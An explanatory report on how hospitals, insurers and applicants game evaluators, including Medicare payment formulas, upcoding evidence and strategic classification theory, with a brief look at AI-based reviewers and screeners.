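# How people and organisations judged by AI evaluators learn to game them

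## Formula-based payment, AI evaluators and what counts as gaming

An evaluator is a rule, model or institution that scores a submission and so decides a payment, a place or an acceptance. The people and organisations it judges, the submitters, control some of the information it receives, and many use that control to raise their score. This is improvement if they change the quality that the score should measure, and gaming if they change only the information. For example, a job applicant improves by learning to program, but games the evaluator by copying the vocabulary of the job advertisement into a CV.

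Gaming an evaluation is much older than AI. Since 1984 Medicare, the US public health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, has paid hospitals by a formula based on diagnoses the hospitals report. It pays private insurers by a related formula. AI evaluators, in which a machine-learning model produces the score or verdict, are recent. The model is usually a large language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to read and write prose. These models now help judge research papers, job applications and requests for medical treatment. Hospitals have been adapting to Medicare's formula for about forty years, but the record of how people and organisations adapt to AI evaluators covers only a few.

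### How a hospital stay gets its price

Before 1984, Medicare reimbursed hospitals for what they spent, which gave them little reason to spend less. *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of work by the economist Leemore Dafny, describes the system that replaced this. Each stay falls into a diagnosis-related group (DRG), and Medicare pays the hospital a fixed amount for that group, whatever the patient's care cost.

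The core of the calculation is one multiplication: a base rate times the weight of the DRG. The weight expresses how costly patients in that group usually are, compared with the average patient. For fiscal year 2026 the base is $6,753 for operating costs plus $524 for capital, according to MedPAC's *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2024), a guide that the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, an adviser to Congress, keeps up to date. A round $7,000 is therefore close to life. Suppose a patient comes in with pneumonia and the stay falls into a DRG of weight 1.0. The hospital receives $7,000. Now suppose the hospital adds a secondary diagnosis to the claim, and this moves the stay into a DRG of weight 1.5. The hospital receives $10,500. The patient and the treatment may be identical in the two cases, and the extra line is worth $3,500. (Actual payments also vary with local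 wages, teaching duties, the share of poor patients and a few other things, and Medicare pays extra for extraordinarily costly stays.)

A claim carries one principal diagnosis and up to 24 secondary ones. The system starts from 346 basic groups and splits most of them according to whether the patient has a complication or a second illness, which makes 772 groups in all. Without these splits, a hospital full of very sick patients would lose money. But they also let a submitter game the system by changing the secondary diagnoses, without any change in the patient's condition or care. This takes a coder a few minutes, and the only risk is that an auditor objects.

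### How a risk score sets an insurer's payment

In 2025, 55% of people eligible for Medicare were covered by Medicare Advantage, the programme in which private insurers receive a monthly sum for each member and pay for that member's care. MedPAC's *Medicare Advantage Program Payment System* (2024) explains how Medicare calculates this sum. Each insurer bids an amount to cover an average person. If the bid is no higher than a local benchmark, based on traditional Medicare spending in the county, it becomes the base rate. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme, multiplies the base rate by each member's risk score, which is based on age, sex, circumstances such as disability, and recorded diagnoses. At a base rate of $1,000 a month, an insurer receives $800 for a member with a score of 0.8 and $1,500 for a member with a score of 1.5. Without an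 adjustment like this, insurers would profit most by enrolling healthy people and avoiding sick ones.

MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) gives an example from the 2022 rules. For an 80-year-old man who was not on Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes, the insurer received $6,726 a year based on his age and sex, plus $1,284 for uncomplicated diabetes, for a total of $8,010. If the insurer also reported vascular disease, the payment rose by $3,620, or 45%, to $11,630.

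The insurer can find that diagnosis in several ways. Doctors and hospitals put diagnosis codes on the claims they send to the insurer, which passes them on to CMS. *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, describes two ways insurers can add to these codes. They can run health risk assessments, which are questionnaires whose findings count even if nobody treats the condition that year. They can also review members' medical charts, sometimes with AI tools, for conditions that no claim mentioned. KFF found that chart reviews add diagnoses that raise the payment for one member in six.

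Traditional Medicare gives doctors much less reason to do any of this, because it mostly pays them by procedure. CMS estimates the dollar value of each diagnosis from traditional Medicare's claims, where doctors leave many illnesses unrecorded. The cost of treating those illnesses is included in the values of the diagnoses that doctors did record, which inflates them. An insurer that records everything is then paid twice for some illnesses, once through the inflated values and once through the extra codes, even if all its codes are true.

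This report therefore uses the neutral term "coding intensity" for the number and severity of diagnoses recorded for comparable patients, whether or not the diagnoses are accurate.

### What AI evaluators take in and give out

Automated paper reviewers are the simplest case. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes reviewing software that takes a paper as a PDF and returns a summary, lists of strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors and a rating. The people who write the paper control everything in the PDF, including much wording that doesn't affect whether the results are right.

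AI-written reviews are already common. At ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, detection software classed 15,899 of 75,800 reviews, or 21%, as written by AI. Most of these reviewers presumably chose to use AI themselves. Another conference, AAAI 2026, officially supplied AI reviews alongside the human ones.

A résumé screener compares a CV, perhaps with a cover letter and answers to set questions, against a job description. It returns a score, a ranking or a yes or no. The applicant writes nearly all of the input. An employer could check some of it, such as a degree or a previous job, with a phone call, but the description of what the applicant did in each job is much harder to verify.

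Health insurers use AI evaluators both before treatment, when many require doctors to request and justify approval (prior authorisation), and after it, when they review claims. *Administrative AI* (2026), a report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) on a workshop with insurers, health systems and officials, describes models that sort authorisation requests by complexity and support the decision, and others that pick out claims for unusually complex visits and automatically lower the billing level. CMS is also testing AI-assisted prior authorisation in traditional Medicare, for a limited set of services with a high risk of waste. The models assess the clinician's notes, codes and written justification. In a survey of large health systems that PHTI cites, every one had adopted AI tools for clinical documentation, so the evaluator is often assessing text that another model wrote.

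How much a submitter gains from changing a score depends on how the score is used. An AI-written conference review is one opinion among several, and people make the final decision. But when an algorithm automatically lowers a bill, the lower payment stands at least until someone appeals.

### Improvement, fuller reporting, gaming and fraud

If the pneumonia patient in the earlier example has malnutrition as the secondary diagnosis, the hospital can reach $10,500 in four ways. A DRG weight measures how costly the patient's care is, so improving "quality" here has the slightly odd meaning of taking on harder work.

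| | What the hospital does | Does the patient need costlier care? | Is the diagnosis true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | Hires dietitians and starts to admit malnourished patients whom it used to send elsewhere | Yes | Yes |
| Fuller reporting | Has always treated such patients, and now writes the diagnosis down | Yes | Yes |
| Gaming within the rules | Screens everyone, records malnutrition wherever the criteria allow, and treats nobody differently | No | Defensibly |
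| Fraud | Records malnutrition in a well-nourished patient | No | No |

Fuller reporting and gaming both raise a patient's score by changing the record, while the patient's condition stays the same. The increase counts as gaming if the score was already correct, and as fuller reporting if it was too low.

The word "upcoding" blurs this because its definitions differ. *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding* (Dowd, 2025) collects several. One, from the RAND Corporation, covers any coding at a higher level of complexity than a patient would get if payment did not depend on it, which would include the hospital that finally wrote down a real illness. Another covers only recorded diagnoses more severe than the ones the provider made, which is fraud. A more useful definition falls between these two and covers recording diagnoses that bring a higher payment than the patient's condition or care warrants.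 It includes the last two rows of the table but not the second. Dowd thinks that, fraud aside, the extra diagnoses in Medicare Advantage were observed and documented but did not necessarily make the patient more expensive to treat.

An outsider usually can't tell the second row from the third by looking at the claim, because the code and the payment are the same and the chart supports the code in both cases. Treatment data are of limited help, because in both cases diagnoses rise while the hospital treats its patients as before. To separate the two, an outsider has to find out whether the old record was incomplete, which means going back to the patients or to evidence that the hospital did not produce for billing.

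Researchers repeatedly have trouble separating gaming from more accurate recording. *Too Sick to be True*, a February 2026 analysis of Medicare claims from skilled nursing facilities, followed coding within individual patients' episodes of care after a new payment model came in. Coding intensity rose, particularly in for-profit facilities, and so did the recording of conditions that depend heavily on documentation. The difference between for-profit and other facilities may point to gaming, but the study concludes that part of the rise may be more accurate recording of existing illness, which the new payment model was meant to encourage. MedPAC likewise holds that the data are often not enough to separate the causes of higher coding in Medicare Advantage.

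A payer that cannot tell the cases apart can still cut everyone's rates. When CMS replaced its 538 DRGs with 745 finer ones for fiscal year 2008, it expected hospitals to code more thoroughly and announced a 1.2% payment cut to offset this, which Congress halved to 0.6% before the fiscal year began. CMS's *Improving Medicare's Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2007) cited substantial evidence that new payment systems raise total payments without a matching rise in how ill patients are. The American Hospital Association (AHA) did not accept this premise, and told its members the cut was aimed at what CMS "claims" would be the effect of coding changes. A cut of this kind protects the budget, but it also reduces payments to hospitals whose patients really did get sicker and to hospitals that changed nothing.

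Which row a hospital is in may not matter for the budget. PHTI warns that AI coding tools could raise health-care costs even if every code they add is accurate, because the prices were set when people recorded less.

The same four cases arise with research papers. Authors can run an experiment that their paper lacked, or report one that they had run but left out. They can have a language model rewrite the text purely for effect, which can raise an AI reviewer's rating and, as Baumann and colleagues point out, breaks no current conference policy. They can also invent data, which is fraud. As before, the boundary between fuller reporting and gaming is hard to draw, and readers can disagree about which side a rewrite falls on when it makes a sound result easier to follow.

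### Why the health-care record is a useful precedent

Anyone can look up the hospital formula, and CMS must update its hospital rates every year. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) summarises the latest rule, which came out on 31 July 2026 and raised the rates by 2.3%. A researcher can therefore work out what an extra diagnosis was worth before checking whether hospitals began to report it more often. The sums are also large enough to make the effort worthwhile for submitters. Medicare is projected to pay Medicare Advantage insurers $615 billion in 2026, and Medicare and its beneficiaries spent $109.3 billion on inpatient care under the hospital formula in fiscal year 2023.

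The rules also change on known dates, which gives researchers something close to an experiment. Until 1988 many DRGs came in pairs, with a better-paid code for patients who had complications or were at least 70, and a lower-paid one for younger patients without complications. Medicare then dropped the age criterion because older patients without complications turned out to cost about the same as younger ones. The payment for the better-paid code in each pair rose by 11% on average, and the payment for the other fell by 6%. The patients themselves had not changed, so if hospitals suddenly recorded more complications, the new prices were the most likely explanation.

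Dafny could test that suspicion because hospital care can be measured in other ways. According to NBER, she compared the coding changes with length of stay, number of surgeries, days in intensive care and deaths in hospital. Researchers have similarly used laboratory results and medical records to check whether Medicare Advantage members have the illnesses their insurers report. It is hard to think of an equivalent for a job application or a conference paper, where the evaluator's opinion is often the only measurement.

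The comparison may fail in other ways. Hospitals and insurers file thousands of claims and employ specialists to do it, whereas a job applicant acts alone and may never learn why an application failed. Hospitals and insurers also work from a published formula, while someone facing an AI evaluator has to guess or find out by trial what changes the score, and even the model's owner may not be able to explain the model. Free text can also be changed in countless small ways, most of which no rule forbids, whereas a diagnosis code is either on the claim or not.

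## Why a scoring rule invites gaming: the strategic classification model

A hospital coding a claim and an applicant rewriting a CV both weigh the benefit of a higher score against the effort and expense of changing the information behind it. Strategic classification, a branch of machine-learning theory, studies what happens when every submitter makes this calculation and the evaluator expects it.

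*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard model. Its opening example is a school that wants to admit promising pupils. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child will do, so the school could use it for admissions. But books are cheap, and parents who knew the rule could fill an attic with unread ones.

### A game in which the evaluator moves first

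The evaluator publishes a rule f, which takes a submitter's inputs x and returns accept or reject. The submitter sees the rule and may replace x with other inputs x', at a gaming cost c(x, x'). The best response is the x' that maximises f(x') − c(x, x'), where f(x') is the value of the resulting decision. A submitter whom the rule already accepts changes nothing. Any other submitter finds the passing inputs with the lowest gaming cost, and switches to them if that cost is less than the value of acceptance.

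The evaluator wants to accept the people whose original inputs qualify them. It chooses a rule first and people then respond, which economists call a Stackelberg game. Because the evaluator can work out everyone's best response in advance, it picks the rule that will sort people correctly after they have gamed it. In the model, people can't change whether they qualify, so any change they make to their inputs is gaming, even if they are qualified.

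Suppose, for example, that each submitter has a single input, that these inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that only those who start at 0.6 or above truly qualify. Passing is worth 1, and raising the input costs 5 per unit. Nobody will spend more than 1 to pass, so nobody will raise their input by more than 0.2.

An evaluator that ignores gaming sets the cutoff at 0.6. Everyone above 0.4 then passes, including a fifth of all submitters who aren't qualified. If the evaluator raises the cutoff to 0.8, someone who starts at 0.59 would have to spend 1.05 to pass and gives up, so all the qualified people pass and no one else does. But qualified people who start between 0.6 and 0.8 now have to raise their inputs too, and they spend 0.5 each on average, or 0.1 when averaged over all submitters. Total spending on gaming is the same under both cutoffs, but the higher one shifts it from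 unqualified people to qualified people.

If a new tool cuts the gaming cost to 2.5 per unit, submitters can move by 0.4, and the cutoff has to rise to 1.0 to keep out everyone below 0.6. If the cost falls any further, no cutoff can keep them all out, because inputs cannot exceed 1. At a cost of 2, for example, even a cutoff of 1.0 lets in everyone above 0.5. Below a cost of 1.25, the evaluator would make fewer mistakes by rejecting everybody.

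| Gaming cost per unit | Cutoff | Who passes | Wrong decisions | Average cost of passing for a qualified person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | Everyone above 0.4 | 20% | 0 |
| 5 | 0.7 | Everyone above 0.5 | 10% | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.8 | Everyone above 0.6 | 0% | 0.25 |
| 2.5 | 1.0 | Everyone above 0.6 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.0 | Everyone above 0.5 | 10% | 0.40 |

### What the theorems establish

With one input, the evaluator only has to choose a cutoff. Real submissions have many inputs, and there are far too many possible rules to try them all. Hardt and colleagues show that the problem is still manageable if the cost of gaming is "separable", meaning that it has the form max(0, c₂(x') − c₁(x)). The first term, c₂, depends only on the new inputs x', the second, c₁, depends only on the old inputs x, and the cost is never less than zero. The books example fits this form, since going from 50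 books to 100 costs the price of 50 more.

The proof works by reducing any rule, however complicated, to a single cutoff. A submitter who wants to pass will choose the easiest inputs to produce among those the rule accepts, so the difficulty of producing them determines who passes. The evaluator can therefore replace the rule with one that accepts everything at least that hard to produce, and exactly the same people will pass. The evaluator again has only one number to choose. It can take a sample of people whose true status it knows, calculate how many mistakes each cutoff would cause after gaming, and pick the cutoff that causes the fewest.

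Hardt and colleagues prove that this procedure gets as close as the evaluator likes to the best accuracy that any rule could achieve against gaming. The number of examples and the computing time grow only moderately as the evaluator demands more precision. The result holds for any true standard, even one that ordinary learning algorithms cannot learn efficiently. It also extends to costs that are the minimum of several separable functions, although the computing time grows exponentially with the number of functions. For costs in general, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, even if the cost behaves like an ordinary distance and the evaluator knows every submitter's true status, so no efficient method exists unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false.

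The positive theorem's guarantee is limited because the best accuracy achievable against gaming can still be poor. In the example with a cost of 2, at least 10% of decisions are wrong at every possible cutoff. The evaluator can also separate people only by how expensive their starting inputs are, so it does well only if the expensive inputs are the relevant ones.

Separability is a strong assumption too. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that it has an odd consequence, which is that moving between any two sets of inputs must cost nothing in at least one direction. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) notes, about a similar assumption, that a college applicant cannot get a higher exam score for free by accepting a worse extracurricular record.

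Ignoring gaming can still be much worse than using a simplified model of how hard it is to game the rule. In *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), a spam-detection rule was 81% accurate on unmanipulated data but only about 54% accurate once simulated spammers could change their inputs. Guessing would have been 50% accurate. The simulated spammers responded perfectly, which real ones may not.

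### Who pays for a stricter cutoff

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, object that most researchers on the subject consider only the evaluator's accuracy. They define the "social burden" of a rule as the average cost a qualified person would have to bear to pass, whether or not they choose to. In the example, a cutoff of 0.8 creates a cost of 0.1 per head of population, which falls entirely on the 40% who qualify, so the social burden is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.

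They prove that the evaluator cannot avoid this trade-off, provided that looking worse takes no effort and looking better takes more effort the further one goes. As the cutoff rises from the level that ignores gaming, accuracy improves up to a peak and then falls, while the burden never falls. Any rule that is more accurate than the one that ignores gaming therefore puts a greater burden on qualified people.

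The evaluator can stop short of the peak. In the example, a cutoff of 0.7 removes half of the mistakes while imposing a quarter of the burden. Milli and colleagues think a compromise like this is often right. They give the case of an aid organisation after a natural disaster. The people who need help most may find it very hard to prove it, but false claims use up money that could have gone to others.

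The table also shows that honest people bear a greater burden when gaming is easier. When the cost per unit halves from 5 to 2.5, the burden doubles from 0.25 to 0.50, because the cutoff has to rise so far that every qualified person must game to pass. The payment cut CMS announced for 2008 had a similar effect on hospitals that went on coding as before.

### When some submitters can game more cheaply

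So far everyone has had the same gaming cost. Suppose instead that half of the submitters face a cost of 10 per unit, perhaps because they have no one to help them, so they can move by only 0.1. With the cutoff at 0.8, the high-cost submitters who start between 0.6 and 0.7, 5% of all submitters, are qualified but fail. Lowering the cutoff to 0.7 lets them pass, but it also lets in the low-cost submitters who start between 0.5 and 0.6, who are unqualified and make up another 5%. Any cutoff between 0.7 and 0.8 rejects some qualified submitters and accepts some unqualified ones, and these errors always add up to 5% of all submitters.

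Hu and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally. If the evaluator must use one rule for everyone, its sensible cutoffs lie between the right one for the high-cost group and the right one for the low-cost group. Any cutoff in that range wrongly accepts only low-cost people and wrongly rejects only high-cost people. With evenly spread inputs, equal groups and linear costs, as in the example, every cutoff in the range is equally accurate. The strictest is best if each further step costs more than the last, and the most lenient is best if each costs less. Separate cutoffs for the two groups would solve the problem, but the law often forbids them, and the evaluator may not know who belongs to which group.

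Hu and colleagues show that helping the disadvantaged group can backfire. If the evaluator in the example pays half of the high-cost group's gaming costs, everyone can move by 0.2, so the evaluator raises the cutoff from 0.7 to 0.8 and no longer makes mistakes. The same members of the disadvantaged group pass as before, but their spending, averaged over the whole group, rises from 0.05 to 0.1 per head. Low-cost submitters between 0.5 and 0.6 no longer pass, and the other low-cost submitters below 0.8 pay more. Only the evaluator is better off. Giving every applicant the same writing software could have this effect if employers respond by asking for more polished applications.

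Groups can also carry unequal burdens when gaming is equally hard for them. Milli and colleagues analysed 301,536 US credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Assuming that raising a score by one point is equally hard for everyone, they calculated that each increase in the cutoff widens the gap in burden between the two groups. The gaming is hypothetical, since the data do not record what anyone did to raise a score.

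### Muddled information

Unequal gaming costs also make a submitted input evidence of the submitter's gaming costs. In the mixed population with the cutoff at 0.8, low-cost submitters who start between 0.6 and 0.8 all move to exactly 0.8, as do high-cost submitters who start between 0.7 and 0.8. Two-thirds of the inputs at 0.8 therefore come from low-cost submitters. An input of 0.65 always comes from a high-cost submitter, who is qualified but whom the evaluator rejects. Before anything depended on the inputs, neither value would have been evidence of gaming costs.

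Frankel and Kartik (2019) study this effect in general in *Muddled Information*. In their model, people differ in their gaming ability and in their "natural action", which is what they would submit if nothing depended on it. When the stakes rise or gaming gets easier, submissions reveal more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. In the example, raising the value of passing from 1 to 2 lets submitters move twice as far, and the lowest achievable error rate rises from 5% to 10%.

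The same thing happens when a payment rises steadily with a score, as it does in Medicare Advantage, and there is no cutoff. Frankel and Kartik (2020), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, consider a person with natural action η (eta) and gaming ability γ (gamma). This person's best response is to submit

η + mβγ

where β (beta) is the extra payment per unit of input and m is how easily people can manipulate the data. Suppose that natural actions and gaming abilities vary equally across people and are unrelated, and that mβ is 1. Natural actions then account for half of the variation in what people submit. If the payment per unit doubles, their share falls to a fifth. An evaluator can limit the damage by giving such inputs less weight than their predictive value suggests.

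Gaming does harm only because people differ in their ability to game. If everyone had the same γ, every submission would rise by the same amount, and the evaluator could subtract it. Frankel and Kartik also show that an evaluator can lose information when others start to look at the same submissions. This could matter for hiring, because if many employers use the same AI screener, an applicant who learns to game it benefits with all of them.

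But a score that reflects gaming ability isn't always a worse score. Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, tested this with Brazil's national school exam, the ENEM. Many pupils took the exam anyway because the government used it to rate schools. From 2009, federal universities began to use it for admissions, some of them years later than others, so similar pupils sat the same exam with very different stakes. Where the stakes were high, the gap between private-school and public-school pupils grew by about 10%, probably because the private schools prepared their pupils for the test. Yet the scores became better at predicting who would stay at university and graduate, with correlations 10–30% higher. (The results for earnings were inconclusive.)

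The Brazilian result does not refute the theory, because the theory is about natural actions and the universities cared about academic potential. Private-school pupils improved on a wide range of skills that are also useful at university, so much of their preparation was probably improvement rather than gaming. Pupils who are good at preparing for exams may also be more diligent. An applicant probably learns less from having software rewrite a CV, so the result may not carry over to AI evaluators.

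### Do people respond as the model assumes?

The model assumes that submitters know the rule, that the evaluator knows their gaming costs, and that everyone finds the exact best response. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025), which compares the model with responses written by language models, describes how well it fits real people as an open question.

Researchers can measure how hard different behaviours are to manipulate. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya, where many lenders calculate credit scores from the way people use their phones. An app recorded participants' phone use and, in some weeks, paid them to change one habit. For each cent offered per action, they sent about 25 more texts a week but called only 0.5 more people during working hours. Incoming calls and texts, which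 depend on other people, were harder to manipulate than outgoing ones.

People also differed a lot in their ability to game. The person at the 90th percentile found gaming 2.5 times as easy as the person at the 10th. Those who reported good technical skills had an advantage of only about 10%, so asking about such skills would not have identified the best gamers. This variation supports the assumption in Hu and colleagues' model that gaming is harder for some people than for others. But measuring that difficulty took a large experiment, and most evaluators have never run one.

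When Björkegren and colleagues told participants how the app would judge them, the predictions of standard models became 23% less accurate on average. Job applicants who face an AI screener get no such explanation, so the strategic classification model is a better description of where their behaviour may end up than of their first few attempts. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) replaces the model's exact best response with imitation.

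The assumption that people choose their exact best response has the weakest support. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) asked 100 people in the US to advise a relative on a college application that an AI system would assess. Each had ten hours to divide between two or four parts of the application, such as the résumé and the cover letter. A bar chart showed exactly how much each part counted, and the instructions explained how many points each hour would add.

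When the parts counted about equally, 35 of 52 participants found a best division, but only 6 of 48 did when the parts counted unequally. Most spent too little time on the most important part, and with four parts they fell short by about four hours on average. In the four-part version, any time spent on the LinkedIn profile was wasted, but 18 of 24 participants spent some on it anyway. The task was short and hypothetical, though, with one attempt and no reward for a good answer. A hospital's billing department works on the same problem every day and sees the results in its income, so it should come much closer to the best response.

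Ebrahimi and colleagues show that an evaluator can do worse against submitters who make mistakes than against perfect ones, if qualified people fall short of the cutoff while unqualified people overshoot it. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a rule built for perfectly rational submitters can fail. "Over-defense" means guarding against gaming that never happens. If the evaluator in the example sets the cutoff at 0.8 but nobody games, it rejects everyone between 0.6 and 0.8, which is half of the qualified people. "Under-defense" means allowing for less gaming than occurs. People who overestimate their chances or dread rejection may move by 0.3 even though passing isn't worth so large a move, and a cutoff of 0.8 then lets in everyone above 0.5.

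Both problems make it risky to set a cutoff by calculation alone. Milli and colleagues suggest starting near the naive cutoff and raising it gradually as submitters learn how the rule works.

### Five predictions

In the experiments, the model predicted the direction of people's responses better than their exact size. It makes five predictions about how submitters will adapt, and none of them depends on their finding the perfect response.

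1. Larger payoff gaps bring larger responses. If passing is worth 2 in the example, people will move by up to 0.4, where before they would move by 0.2 at most. Likewise, when Medicare raises the extra payment for patients with complications, hospitals should record more complications, especially in the groups where the payment rose most.

2. Reported inputs move while quality does not. The model assumes this, since it gives submitters no way to improve, so real data could easily contradict it. Testing it takes a measure of quality that submitters do not control, and even then fuller reporting can look like gaming.

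3. The cheapest inputs move first. What counts is the cost of an input relative to its weight in the score. Hu and colleagues prove that when costs are linear, a submitter should put all effort into the input with the best ratio. If each further change costs more than the last, the effort spreads to other inputs, but the cheap ones still move most. Applicants should therefore change the wording of a CV long before they take another course.

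4. Submitters with low gaming costs gain most. With a cutoff of 0.8 and the mixed population, gaming brings the low-cost half a net gain of 0.1 per head and the high-cost half only 0.05. In health care, the winners should be organisations with specialist coding staff.

5. Cheaper gaming makes the response wider and faster. When the cost falls from 5 to 2.5 and the cutoff stays at 0.8, the share of submitters for whom gaming pays doubles from 20% to 40%. The prediction about speed needs an extra assumption, because nothing in the model takes time. If submitters find out what works by trying things, then a tool that makes each attempt cheaper should also help them find it sooner.

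## How hospitals and insurers raised recorded severity

Recorded severity may rise because patients have become sicker. To test this explanation, researchers look for cases in which a payment changed but the patients did not, or in which similar patients came under different payment rules. Economists have found several in hospital care and health insurance. These cases mostly provide convincing evidence against the explanation that patients became sicker, but they are much less useful for distinguishing gaming from fuller reporting.

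### The repricing of 1988

Most changes in Medicare's hospital prices are useless for this purpose, because Medicare normally pays more for a diagnosis when treating it has become more expensive, possibly because the patients are sicker. But in 1988 Medicare removed the age criterion from the paired codes, which took uncomplicated older patients out of the better-paid codes. The remaining patients were costlier on average, so the weights of those codes went up, although no patient had become more expensive to treat.

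Dafny and Dranove (2006), in *Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control*, count 190 paired codes out of 473 and calculate that the payment for recording a complication rose by about $550 per admission. Reclassifying patients could add five percentage points to a hospital's operating margin, when typical margins were below 2%.

*How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny, 2005) compared pairs of codes in which the price gap had widened by different amounts. Hospitals moved patients into the better-paid codes most where the gap had grown most, which brought them an extra $330–425 million a year. Sicker patients alone would not explain this pattern, because complications should then have risen in all pairs, regardless of price. Hospitals did not admit more patients with the diagnoses that now paid better, and they did not treat those patients more intensively, except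 for elective diagnoses.

Fuller reporting is harder to rule out. Before 1988, a hospital gained nothing by recording a complication for a 75-year-old, because age alone secured the better-paid code. Afterwards, recording the complication raised the payment, so some of the increase probably came from hospitals writing down problems that their older patients had always had. They would also have done this most where it paid best. Dafny's comparison is therefore strong evidence that hospitals code in response to prices, but it doesn't show how many of the extra complications were real.

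In *How do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?*, Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin (2019) argue that accurate coding costs money, so an honest hospital will do more of it when it pays better. In their tests, this explanation fitted hospitals' behaviour better than false coding did.

### Pneumonia before and after the lawsuits

Doctors often find it hard to distinguish pneumonia from the illnesses Medicare calls respiratory infections, for which it paid hospitals about $2,000 more. In *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, Silverman and Skinner (2001) tracked the share of patients with either diagnosis whom hospitals put in the most expensive diagnosis-related group (DRG), the category that Medicare uses to set payment. Between 1989 and 1996, that share rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that remained not-for-profit, 23 points at those that remained for-profit, and 37 points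 at those that converted to for-profit ownership.

For-profit hospitals might have attracted sicker patients, but it is hard to see why this would have happened so quickly at hospitals that had merely changed owners. Use of the expensive code then dropped significantly after 1996, following lawsuits against hospital chains and bad publicity. This drop is also hard to explain by how sick patients were, because lawsuits and publicity don't make pneumonia less severe. Some hospitals may have overreacted and stopped recording real severe infections, so the drop is not an exact measure of the earlier gaming.

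Silverman and Skinner found some evidence that in markets where for-profit hospitals were common, not-for-profit hospitals were almost as likely to upcode as for-profit ones.

More recent estimates for hospitals are larger but less certain. Crespin et al. (2024), in *Upcoding linked to up to two thirds of growth in highest intensity*, studied hospital stays in five US states. According to Axios' *Hospital billing practices won billions in extra payments, study finds* (2024), stays coded at the highest intensity rose by 41% between 2011 and 2019, compared with the 13% the researchers would have expected. Crespin et al. link the increase in upcoding since 2011 to $14.6 billion of hospital payments in 2019, of which Medicare paid $4.6 billion and private health plans $5.8 billion. These estimates treat growth above the expected figure as upcoding, so they are too high if that figure leaves out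 some way in which patients became sicker.

### Birth weights in Germany

The best evidence of outright false recording comes from German maternity wards. Until 2003, hospitals received a daily rate for looking after premature babies. The DRG system that replaced it pays a fixed sum that depends heavily on birth weight and jumps at eight thresholds. In 2010, a hospital received about €13,400 more for a surviving baby of 1,499 grams than for one of 1,500 grams. Babies lose around 10% of their weight in the first few days, so nobody can check the recorded birth weight later, and staff can take a few grams off it with almost no risk.

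Jürges and Köberlein (2015), in *What explains DRG upcoding in neonatology?*, examined about 10 million births between 1996 and 2010. In 2008, hospitals recorded 742 babies in the 20 grams below the 1,500-gram threshold and only 65 in the 20 grams from the threshold upwards. True birth weights would not be distributed this way. They estimate that between 2003 and 2010 hospitals moved the recorded weights of about 12,000 babies below a threshold, and so received €114 million too much, or roughly €9,400 per baby. The estimated annual number grew from 562 in 2003, when the payment system was still voluntary, to 2,012 in 2010.

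| Threshold | Extra payment for a surviving baby just below it, 2010 | Estimated babies shifted below it, 2003–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 g | €500 | 250 |
| 750 g | €16,100 | 665 |
| 875 g | €17,600 | 114 |
| 1,000 g | €11,900 | 1,941 |
| 1,250 g | €6,900 | 1,160 |
| 1,500 g | €13,400 | 3,908 |
| 2,000 g | €9,800 | 3,051 |
| 2,500 g | €3,000 | 1,044 |

Better scales or a change in rounding habits could also have altered the recorded weights. Jürges and Köberlein therefore looked at 700, 1,100, 1,300 and 1,700 grams, where the payment does not change, and found no shift when the DRGs came in. They also found none among stillborn babies, whose recorded weight doesn't affect what the hospital receives because they need no neonatal care. Some shifting at 1,000 and 1,500 grams predated the DRGs, possibly because hospitals look better if they report more very small babies and a higher survival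 rate among them.

Hospitals can't defend the lower recorded weights as fuller reporting, because a baby has only one birth weight. The lower figure didn't benefit the baby either. Reif, Wichert and Wuppermann examined all German hospital births from 2005 to 2011 and found that the quantity and quality of care were no different for babies with a recorded weight below a payment threshold.

### How Geruso and Layton separate coding from selection

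Private Medicare plans are harder to study than hospitals because people choose whether to join them. A plan with high risk scores may have sicker members, or it may code their diagnoses more intensively. In the years after risk scores were introduced, private plans attracted healthier people and so reported lower average scores than traditional Medicare. Simply comparing average scores would have missed any extra coding.

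In *Upcoding*, Geruso and Layton (2015) avoid the problem by averaging the scores of everyone on Medicare in a county, whichever kind of coverage they have. Suppose a county has 1,000 people in traditional Medicare with an average score of 1.0, and 100 of the healthier ones, with an average score of 0.8, move to a private plan. If the plan codes exactly as traditional Medicare does, its members still average 0.8 and the average of those who stayed rises to 1.022, but the county average remains 1.0 because switching coverage doesn't change how ill people are.

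If the plan's coding adds 0.064 to each member's score, its members average 0.864, which still makes them look healthier than the others. But the county average rises to 1.0064. Dividing the increase of 0.0064 by 0.1, the share of the population that moved, gives the coding difference of 0.064. The calculation works whether the people who move are healthy or sick.

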